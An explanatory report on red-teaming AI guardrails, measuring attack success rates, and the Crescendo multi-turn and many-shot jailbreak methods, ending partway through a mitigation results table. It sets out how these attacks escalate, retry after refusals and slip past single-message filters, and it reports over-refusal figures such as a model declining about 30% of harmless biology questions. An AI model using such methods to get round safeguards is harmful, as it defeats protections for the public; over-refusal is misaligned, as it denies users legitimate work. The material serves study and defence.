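# Multi-turn and many-shot jailbreak testing of AI guardrails, and the design of bounty programmes

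## Guardrails, jailbreaks and how a break is counted

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI language model from giving help its developer has decided to withhold, such as help with making a pathogen more dangerous or breaking into a hospital's network. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn from enormous amounts of text, and much of the knowledge that makes them useful to a biologist or a security engineer would also help someone with bad intentions. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets the model to give the withheld help anyway.

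Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent, or in the public interest, to find its weaknesses. Developers, government institutes and academic groups red-team language models, and some companies pay outsiders for the breaks they report. The public mostly sees the results as a percentage, the attack success rate. This rate is easy to misread, partly because a deployed guardrail has several layers and a test may cover only one.

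### The layers of a guardrail

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, sorts protective measures into five groups in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to refuse, detect dangerous use automatically and step in, control who gets access, and help governments and others build their own defences. Training data that could help someone modify a pathogen also supports vaccine work, so developers rely more on the other measures than on keeping knowledge out. They layer these measures so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next.

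OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report for a family of three models, describes one such stack in detail. The innermost layer is refusal training, which builds a guardrail into the model by training it on examples of prohibited requests until it declines them. The resulting refusals depend on the text the model is processing, normally the conversation so far, and don't take into account what the same person asked in a separate conversation.

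Safety classifiers are separate models that score the main model's inputs or outputs and block the dangerous ones. GPT-5.6 has a two-tier system that scans every conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the content touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger models, OpenAI added classifiers that read internal activations, the numerical states the model passes through while composing an answer. These classifiers can pause the answer partway through while another check runs. On a deliberately hard test set, the two-tier system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, so about one in five of those cybersecurity examples would get through if this system were the only safeguard. OpenAI trains the model's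 refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

Account monitoring is slower and covers more. When an account's activity crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send the account to automated and sometimes human review, and may then restrict or ban it. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their own users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks an identifier when it is confident that a violation has occurred, and can remove the whole organisation's access after repeated violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a milder response, which is to add instructions to the model's prompt in real time when a classifier detects that a user may want spam or malware.

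The layers differ most in observation scope, or how much a monitor examines at once, which can be one turn, one session or several linked sessions. An attack that looks harmless at one scope may be obvious at a wider one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company therefore widened the context of its monitoring for high-risk users.

### Kinds of jailbreak

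Suppose a bookshop's chat assistant has one rule, never to give away how a novel ends. If a customer asks it to write the blurb for an imaginary sequel, and the blurb reveals who survived, that is a jailbreak. Kumari's newspaper guide *Explained* (November 2026) lists other ways people disguise such requests, including role-play, coded language and odd spellings.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of forbidden requests without redesign. The sequel trick would be one if it worked for every novel in the shop. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because causing serious harm usually takes several steps, and an attacker can use the same technique at each one. OpenAI concedes that some will probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

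A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages. The customer asks who appears in the opening chapter, then who is still speaking halfway through, then who speaks last. No single message asks for the ending, so a classifier that reads one message at a time is unlikely to flag any of them.

Many-shot jailbreaking needs only one very long message. The customer pastes in a hundred invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant gives away endings, and puts the real question at the bottom. The model tends to continue the pattern.

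In a prompt injection, a third party turns the assistant against its own user. For example, a customer asks the assistant to summarise a page of reviews, on which a stranger has hidden an instruction to recommend one publisher's books. Because the attacker and victim differ from those in a jailbreak, a good score on one problem implies little about the other, and OpenAI's system card reports the two separately.

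### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or more often of target requests, on which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out a common version, which in words is:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful response in up to K attempts ÷ all requests tested

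The attack success rate counts requests rather than attempts, so an attacker who succeeds on a request after 99 failures gets the same credit as one who succeeds on the first try.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a published comparison. An earlier paper had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies only the settings that control a model's randomness, and 31% for a method that optimises a string of characters to add to the request. The first method drew 392 responses for each request and kept the best one, while the second drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap does not establish that the first method is the stronger attack.

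How much would a paper have to disclose for a reader to catch this? Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, give a minimum of six items:

- which behaviours count as prohibited;
- what access the attacker has, and whether the attacker can adapt;
- how many attempts the test allows, and when it stops;
- who judges, and how partial answers score;
- how often the defence blocks harmless requests;
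- which model version, system prompt, settings and tools the test used.

Results from a multi-turn test should include the turn limit as well as the number of attempts. If two papers differ on either, their percentages may measure different things.

A high success rate is poor evidence that a model is unsafe if the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The set also had ten requests on political activities, and they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

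Which layers were running matters just as much. The jailbreak score in OpenAI's system card comes from the model alone, without the production classifiers. In a separate test, OpenAI ran the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% in the company's initial red-teaming campaign, and 0% after engineers added further mitigations. The 0% figure covers only this attack, which the engineers already knew about.

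Published rates also tend to be best-case figures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that two such figures may not be comparable when one attack is far more sensitive to its settings than the other, and recommends reporting results across variants.

### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download, using the same 50 requests throughout. They scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier assigns a risk score. A larger language model scores responses using the published StrongREJECT instructions, which give a refusal zero and otherwise rate how specific and convincing the answer is.

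| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the final responses from one model and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These responses neither refused nor helped. The classifier gave the fictional scenario a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it more than a third, so the disagreement isn't simply a matter of one judge being stricter than another. The study has no independent labels to settle which judge was right, though the keyword figure for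 the translation attack is plainly inflated.

Even a reasonably accurate judge can create differences that do not exist. Let α be the true success rate. The rate a study should expect to measure, Chouldechova and colleagues show, is:

measured rate = (share of real breaks the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two models and still make one look safer, even if both actually break on half of attempts. If the judge catches 90% of real breaks on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of failed attempts, the measured break rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. Studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model.

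Studies also use different cut-offs for counting a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partially successful answer as a success and applies one evaluator's published threshold of 0.25, while Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5 on the score they used. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack, although its experiments also used only small models.

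### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a p = 0.2 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k = 5 attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The increase comes entirely from repeating the same attack.

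Real attempts are seldom independent. Requests differ in difficulty, so a failure on one try suggests the next will fail too. Suppose the average success rate is again 20%, but a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Five tries then succeed on 20% of requests, the same as one try. Most request sets fall between the two cases, so applying the formula to an average rate overstates the result.

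Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. As they raised the randomness of its answers, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which barely changed the single-try rate but made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

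An adaptive attacker changes method after seeing how the defence responds, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Account monitoring lowers the attacker's overall chance of success, because a run of suspicious requests can lead to a ban before one succeeds.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get past a guardrail. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one try per request, the success rate was 0% under every judge. With 100 tries per request, it was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model, while one researcher's informal reading put it near 42%. The model was small and old and nobody had validated the judge, so the figures do not carry over to current commercial systems, but they do suggest that one refusal is weak evidence of a robust guardrail.

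The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, it has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 100 independent harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected reported rates for this kind of error. In one comparison, an attack that draws many samples fell from best to worst after the correction.

A test can avoid fixing k in advance by measuring what a break costs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the price of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. A price is easier than a percentage to compare with a real attacker's resources, but it still depends on the testers' skill and on the judge.

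### False refusals

A false refusal occurs when guardrails block a harmless request. An attack success rate is incomplete without a false refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

OpenAI's biology scores show why both are necessary. They describe the model alone, and higher is better.

| Model | Safe response to severe-risk requests | No false refusal of benign requests |
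|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.989 |

GPT-5.4 has the best score of the three in the safety column, but it also refused about 30% of the harmless biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on safety and refused almost no harmless work. Many researchers would consider that a good trade-off, though some biosecurity specialists might not.

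Each layer produces its own false refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Two days earlier, OpenAI had warned that Astra's extra safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Both can be true, because the model may refuse less while the monitors around it interrupt more, and users experience the combined effect.

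### The bug bounty as a model

In ordinary software security, a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. The company publishes rules on which systems are in scope and which methods are off limits, and it usually promises not to sue anyone who follows them. It reproduces each reported flaw, pays according to severity and fixes the flaw, often before the finder publishes. Companies get many more people testing their product than they could employ, and finders can legally earn money from what they know. The Frontier Model Forum lists bug bounties among the ways to test AI safeguards, alongside internal teams and external red-teamers.

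Software bug bounties need adjusting before they fit jailbreaks. A software flaw can usually be reproduced from a good report, but a jailbreak may work on only one try in twenty, so the rules have to set the number of tries and name the judge. A patch can remove a coding error, but retraining a model against one wording may leave it vulnerable to similar ones, and a stricter classifier may block more requests from honest users. Jailbreaks are also harder to price. Software firms can use CVSS, a common scale for the severity of flaws, but an equivalent for jailbreaks reached only a first draft in November 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports. Anthropic dealt with part of the problem in the bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers by asking for universal jailbreaks, which are rarer than single breaks and more useful to an attacker.

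## Crescendo and gradual escalation across a conversation

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (April 2024), the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan gave the name Crescendo to a multi-turn attack that needs no hostile wording. The attacker opens with a harmless question near the forbidden subject and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps. At each step the attacker asks the model to build on something it has just written, and so rarely has to name the goal. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

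Many earlier jailbreaks relied on recognisable text, such as a stock role-play script or a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. Once developers know the text, they can block it with an input filter. In Crescendo, the attacker writes each message in response to the model's last reply, so there is no fixed text to block. The attacker also needs no access to the model's internals.

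To test whether the build-up matters, the researchers used a three-message conversation to try to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot". The chance was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. When they kept the build-up but named the word in the last message, instead of referring back to the model's reply, it fell below 1%. The chance still climbed to 100% when they deleted the most influential sentence from the model's earlier reply, so no single sentence seems to have been responsible. This is one easy request on one old model, but the drop from 99.9% to under 1% is hard to explain if only the content of the request matters.

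### The 2024 evaluation

The researchers first ran Crescendo by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with ten tasks and at most four attempts at each. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of those, both on Google's Gemini Pro, an output filter blocked the answer, so an ordinary user would not have got it. The researchers confirmed these two jailbreaks by running the model without the filter. The tasks ranged from a drug recipe to a profane rant about inflation, so the count is better evidence of how widely the method works than of how much harm it could do.

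The researchers then automated the attack with a program called Crescendomation. OpenAI's GPT-4 acts as the attacker, reading each reply from the target and writing the next message, for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program removes the refused message from the conversation and tries another wording, up to ten times. The conversation then continues with no trace of the refusal, although the company running the target could still find the refused messages in its logs.

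GPT-4 also served as the judge. A second GPT-4 judge checked the first's reasoning, because the first sometimes didn't mark a reply as a success even when its own reasoning showed that the reply completed the task. The researchers read the highest-scoring replies themselves to look for false positives.

For the main comparison, the researchers used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran four other methods against the same targets with the same judging criteria. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a single prompt repeatedly. Contextual Interaction Attack prepares a series of lead-up questions, and Chain of Attack refines its messages over a conversation. The code for the fourth method, many-shot jailbreaking, was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it with 100 examples instead of the 128 its inventors had suggested. They ran every method ten times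 per request except Chain of Attack, which they ran on its default settings.

| Method | GPT-4, average over runs | GPT-4, at least one success | Gemini Pro, average over runs | Gemini Pro, at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
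| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The paper's abstract puts Crescendo's advantage at 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Readers can easily take these for percentage points, but they match the gap as a share of Crescendo's own rate:

(Crescendo's rate − other method's rate) ÷ Crescendo's rate

On GPT-4, Crescendo scored 56.2% and PAIR 40.0%, a gap equal to 29% of Crescendo's score. In percentage points, Crescendo led by 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and by 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

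Crescendo's lead over many-shot jailbreaking is smaller for an attacker who needs only one success in ten runs. On GPT-4, many-shot jailbreaking broke 86% of the requests at least once, 12 points behind Crescendo. A Crescendo run produces several replies and counts as a success if the judge accepts any of them, while a many-shot run produces only one. These extra chances may explain some of the difference in the averages.

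On 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a second public collection, Crescendo averaged 63.2% against GPT-4, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. The program failed every time on nine requests, but the researchers then succeeded on all nine by hand, so its score underestimates what a skilled person could have done.

Conversations that jailbroke one model also jailbroke others on most tasks, but less often, and almost never on the hardest ones. Some of the replayed messages referred to replies the second model had never given. A developer who tests a new model only against recorded conversations will probably underestimate the risk.

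### Results on later models

OpenAI and Google have since replaced both of the main targets. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran Crescendo on 21 models in a common test with 159 HarmBench requests, a controlled budget and a judge that scores replies on a five-point scale. These are some of the results:

| Target | Crescendo's success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% |
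| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

The 2024 rates aren't comparable with these, since the requests, judge and budget all differ. Within the table, the rate for OpenAI's models fell by more than 50 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while Gemini 3 Pro was still jailbroken on most requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that results for commercial models may reflect safeguards around the model as well as the model itself, so it isn't clear which accounts for GPT-5's lower rate.

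Zhang and colleagues also tested the 2024 ranking. When each method used its original settings and its own judge, Chain of Attack beat Crescendo on GPT-4o by 92.5% to 74.2%, the reverse of the 2024 order. They then limited every method to ten exchanges with the target and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Chain of Attack fell to 44.7% and Crescendo to 67.3%. Under these rules, Crescendo did best of five methods on three of four targets. On the fourth, GPT-5, X-Teaming led it by 25.2% to 18.3%. These results support the claim that Crescendo is a strong attack more than they support the size of the lead first reported for it.

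*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Crescendo did better against Claude Opus 4.6 than TROJail, a model trained specifically for attacks, which succeeded on 11.0% of AdvBench requests within ten attempts.

### Why a filter that reads one message misses the attack

Microsoft admitted in an April 2024 blog post, *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, that its standard prompt filter could not detect Crescendo at first. The filter checked each message for harmful intent, and no single message contained any.

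Late in an escalating attack, the user might write "make that part longer". The word "that" refers to something in the model's previous reply, which a filter that reads one user message doesn't receive. People drafting cover letters send the same words, so a threshold low enough to catch the attacker will block the cover-letter writers as well. No threshold can separate the two conversations, because the information that distinguishes them isn't in the message.

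Refusal training has a related weakness, even though the model processes the whole conversation. According to Microsoft, each new request follows naturally from the model's last response and adds only a little, so the usual warning signs are missing.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) measures how well a detector identifies multi-turn attacks from single messages. The detector compares the gradient a prompt produces in a language model, roughly the direction in which training on that prompt would push the model, with a signature of unsafe prompts. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks an attack above an ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.81 on single messages from multi-turn attacks written by people and 0.50 on single messages from successful automated Crescendo attacks.

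Giving this detector more of the user's messages made it worse. With three or more, its score fell well below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary chat. One possible explanation given in the study is that real users write emotional or adversarial-sounding messages, while Crescendo's are polished and calm. The detector read only the user's side of each conversation, so the result doesn't rule out that a filter that also read the model's replies would do better.

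An output filter has an advantage because the last reply contains the forbidden material, however innocent the request for it was. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, wrote that output filters were the only defence they knew of against multi-turn jailbreaks. But the 2024 paper points out that misinformation is hard to identify from the text alone, and that swapping letters for similar symbols can complicate detection.

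### What happens inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined the model's internal activations to look for why these attacks work. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with a version that other researchers had hardened using circuit breakers, a training method that changes the model's internal states on harmful text until they no longer resemble the original ones. This disrupts the model when it starts to write such text. The harmful examples in that training were single exchanges.

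Across ten harmful goals, automated Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the version hardened with circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training. The 54.2% and 3.8% figures come from different tests, and rates on the hardened model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% depending on the goal. Still, the 50-point gap suggests that protection against single prompts carried over poorly to conversations.

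The team then trained a probe, a small classifier that labels a model's internal states as harmful or benign. Its training data came from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign exchanges, each with one request and one reply. For both models, the probe correctly classified at least 99.7% of exchanges that were not in its training data.

For the main experiment, the team took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final harmful reply fixed, word for word. They changed only k, the number of most recent exchanges that the model processed, counting the last one. For each k they calculated:

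harmful share = tokens of the final reply labelled harmful ÷ all tokens of the final reply

A token is a word or part of a word. As k rose, the harmful share tended to fall in both models, usually with a sharp drop between k = 1 and k = 2. When the whole conversation was included, the internal states for the final reply were closer to those for benign text. When the team kept the same reply but replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share rose markedly.

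Two further tests help separate the possible causes. The team pasted the earlier conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the model's replies as its own, and the harmful share stayed almost the same. They also blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. This raised the harmful share in some conversations and made much less difference in others, where the user's messages probably had most of the influence. The model's earlier replies therefore matter as context, but there is little sign that they have more influence because the model wrote them. Pasting in the conversation isn't a practical shortcut for an attacker, who would have to write the model's side as well, but the result is relevant to the dispute over whether separate turns matter at all.

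Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that defences trained on single exchanges learn a boundary between harmful and benign that does not extend to conversations. A circuit breaker can't trip if the model's internal state resembles those it was trained to leave unchanged. This account fits the results, but the evidence comes from only five conversations, one attack and two versions of one small model. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe may be detecting something other than harmfulness. Its training data included no long conversations, so length alone could explain part of the fall.

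### Defences

The researchers reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft three months before publishing. None of the companies asked for a delay, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters.

Microsoft made two changes to its own products. First, it adapted its input filters to check the pattern of the whole conversation. It said that giving existing detectors this wider context significantly reduced Crescendo's effectiveness, even without other improvements, but the post gives no figures. Second, it deployed an "AI Watchdog", a detection system trained on adversarial examples and kept separate from the main model so that instructions aimed at that model should not influence it.

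The 2024 paper suggests using Crescendomation to generate training conversations, so that models learn to refuse this kind of escalation. It also proposes removing harmful material from the training data, though retraining is expensive and removing the material would do little against misinformation. The researchers tested two defences on GPT-4 that don't require retraining and instead wrap every user message in a reminder to put safety first. The reminders made the attack less successful on some of the harder tasks and barely affected others. Giving the attacker more rounds and retries partly reversed the reduction.

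Many guardrail developers have since aimed to assess the whole conversation. As released, Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, scores individual messages, but *TRACE* (2026) adapts it to read the full conversation. Anthropic has also built classifiers that read whole exchanges.

Letting a guardrail see more of the conversation is not enough by itself to stop these attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a guardrail that uses the dialogue history to prevent unsafe turns against a stronger variant of Crescendo, which borrows another method's retry rules. The attack still succeeded on 84.1% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 81.1% of requests to GPT-4o, only a few points below its success rates without the guardrail.

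*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a running record of risk for each conversation, including how far the subject has drifted, what the model has already disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. It also proposes judging guardrails partly by how long they take to detect an attack, because an alarm raised after the harmful reply has been sent is too late to block it.

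## Many-shot jailbreaking with hundreds of examples in one prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker invents the model's side of the conversation and sends the whole dialogue as a single prompt, whereas a Crescendo attack depends on what the target model writes back at each step. Anil, Durmus and colleagues named and measured the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, an Anthropic paper for NeurIPS 2024.

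The attack exploits in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, the model will usually supply the French without being retrained. In a many-shot prompt, the examples show an assistant that never refuses, and the attack relies on the model continuing that pattern.

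Earlier researchers had tried this with a handful of examples, which safety training usually withstood. Anthropic's 2024 blog post on the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, attributes the new danger to the growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The window was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, but by April 2024 some models could take a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. The longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' misuse tests had more than 200 examples and ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, so a 4,000-token window would have held fewer than 20 such examples.

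The target model wrote none of the earlier answers, so it has only one chance to refuse, while a model under a Crescendo attack has one at every turn. The plain version of the attack needs a developer interface that accepts invented assistant messages. Chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not offer one.

A filter that reads a single message receives the entire many-shot attack, including hundreds of openly harmful questions and answers, which gives defenders an advantage they lack against Crescendo. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), a study of long-context attacks, likewise describes many-shot prompts as more susceptible to input filters than prompts padded with harmless text.

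### Success rates in 2024

Anil and colleagues used three kinds of test. The misuse test had requests in four categories of prohibited content. The personality test had yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. The insult test had harmless questions, and its examples showed an assistant answering such questions with abuse. A private model without safety training wrote the harmful answers for the misuse and insult examples.

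For the misuse test, the judge was Claude 2.0 with instructions to separate refusals from potentially harmful replies. It was about 98% accurate on 2,000 responses that people had labelled. Claude 2.0 was also the target, with these results:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
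| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack's success rates were still rising in every category at 205 examples, but a red team that stopped at eight would have concluded that the attack hardly works.

The personality test covered five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All of them gave the undesirable answer nearly every time once the prompt had more than 128 examples. After about eight examples, over half of Claude 2.0's replies were insulting. These results show how widespread the weakness is, but a model that answers yes to a question about psychopathy doesn't help anyone cause harm. The evidence on misuse from these tests comes only from Claude 2.0.

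A separate part of the team repeated the misuse experiment with its own code and 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. PAIR, the best method HarmBench's developers had tried on that model, had succeeded on 2%. The Crescendo researchers also rebuilt the attack, and their version succeeded at least once on most requests to GPT-4. Their result is evidence from a more independent source that the attack worked on models of that period.

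An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge presumably doesn't have hundreds of correct answers to use as examples. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other subjects would work. When the final request was about deception, examples of discrimination alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, mismatched examples weakened the attack, though it still became more effective as the prompt grew. The researchers suggest, but did not demonstrate, that a long and varied enough prompt could serve as a universal jailbreak.

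### The power law

Success rates reveal little while an attack is still failing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, and took its negative logarithm. This quantity, the negative log-likelihood, is 0 if the model is certain to give the answer, 1 if the probability is about 37%, and 2 if it is about 14%. Lower values mean a stronger attack. The average over many requests followed a power law:

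average negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of examples, or shots, in the prompt.
- C is the height of the curve above its floor when there is one example.
- α is the rate at which the curve falls as the number of examples grows.
- K is the floor, which the curve approaches but never crosses.

If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α × log n

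The line's intercept is log C, and α is its steepness. On the psychopathy questions, the results for all five models followed such a line once the prompt had enough examples. The experiments used from one example to a few hundred, although Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited it to shorter prompts.

Researchers cannot convert the law directly into a success rate. A harmful answer several paragraphs long can be worded in so many ways that the probability of any exact version is tiny, and the average values for the misuse test were in the hundreds. A falling curve means the attack is getting stronger, but researchers still have to sample replies to find out when it starts to work.

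Anil and colleagues found similar curves when they tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six harmless benchmarks of logic, trivia and common sense. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, a developer may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging a model's ability to learn a user's preferred format from examples.

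The researchers also worked out how such a law could arise. In their simplified model, one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, takes a vector from each example and averages them. The average of n random examples varies less as n grows, with a variance proportional to 1/n. The rest of the model turns this average into a probability of success. Random deviations from the mean cancel to a first approximation, which leaves an effect proportional to the variance:

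expected success with n examples ≈ success in the limit + constant ÷ n

This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers left testing the idea in real models to future work, so they have shown only that ordinary in-context learning could produce the pattern.

Larger models may be more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples on many tasks and had a higher α, meaning they learned faster from the examples. In an older family of models, however, a formula that kept α the same for every size and let size change only a separate term fitted results on two ordinary benchmarks well. Larger models therefore don't learn faster on every task.

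### Why training delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample conversations, and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies. Both raised C, which made harmful answers less likely at the start, but neither reduced α. The team then trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples that ended in harmless replies, and tested them on prompts of up to 30 examples. C rose again, but α barely changed and K did not change significantly.

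To see what this means for an attacker, set K to zero and α to 0.5, and suppose that training doubles C. If an attack needed n examples before training to reach a given likelihood, it now needs m:

C × n^(−0.5) = 2C × m^(−0.5), so m = 4n

The table applies this to an invented case in which the harmful answer is a single word and C rises from 4 to 8.

| Examples | Chance of the harmful answer before training | Chance after training |
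|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% |

Training helps at every prompt length, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by making the prompt four times as long. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

A delay can still be valuable. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and 16 if α is 0.25. A 70,000-token prompt would grow to 280,000 tokens in the first case and 1.12 million in the second, so only the first would fit in a million-token window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher C might be enough for products with limited windows. They also found that adding another jailbreak technique to each example made the attack work with shorter prompts, so an attacker could offset some of the increase in length.

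### Training that flattened the curve

Training produced a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper. The researchers combined fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips the input of the special markers that label each speaker. An attacker then has to make up labels for the invented dialogue.

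Their training set had about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply, and half of these attacks used made-up speaker labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. Two language models then judged the replies to new attacks, which contained 28 examples each for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others. The ranges below reflect differences between the two judges.

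| Test | Original model | Original model, sanitised input | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, sanitised input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults, same source as training | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

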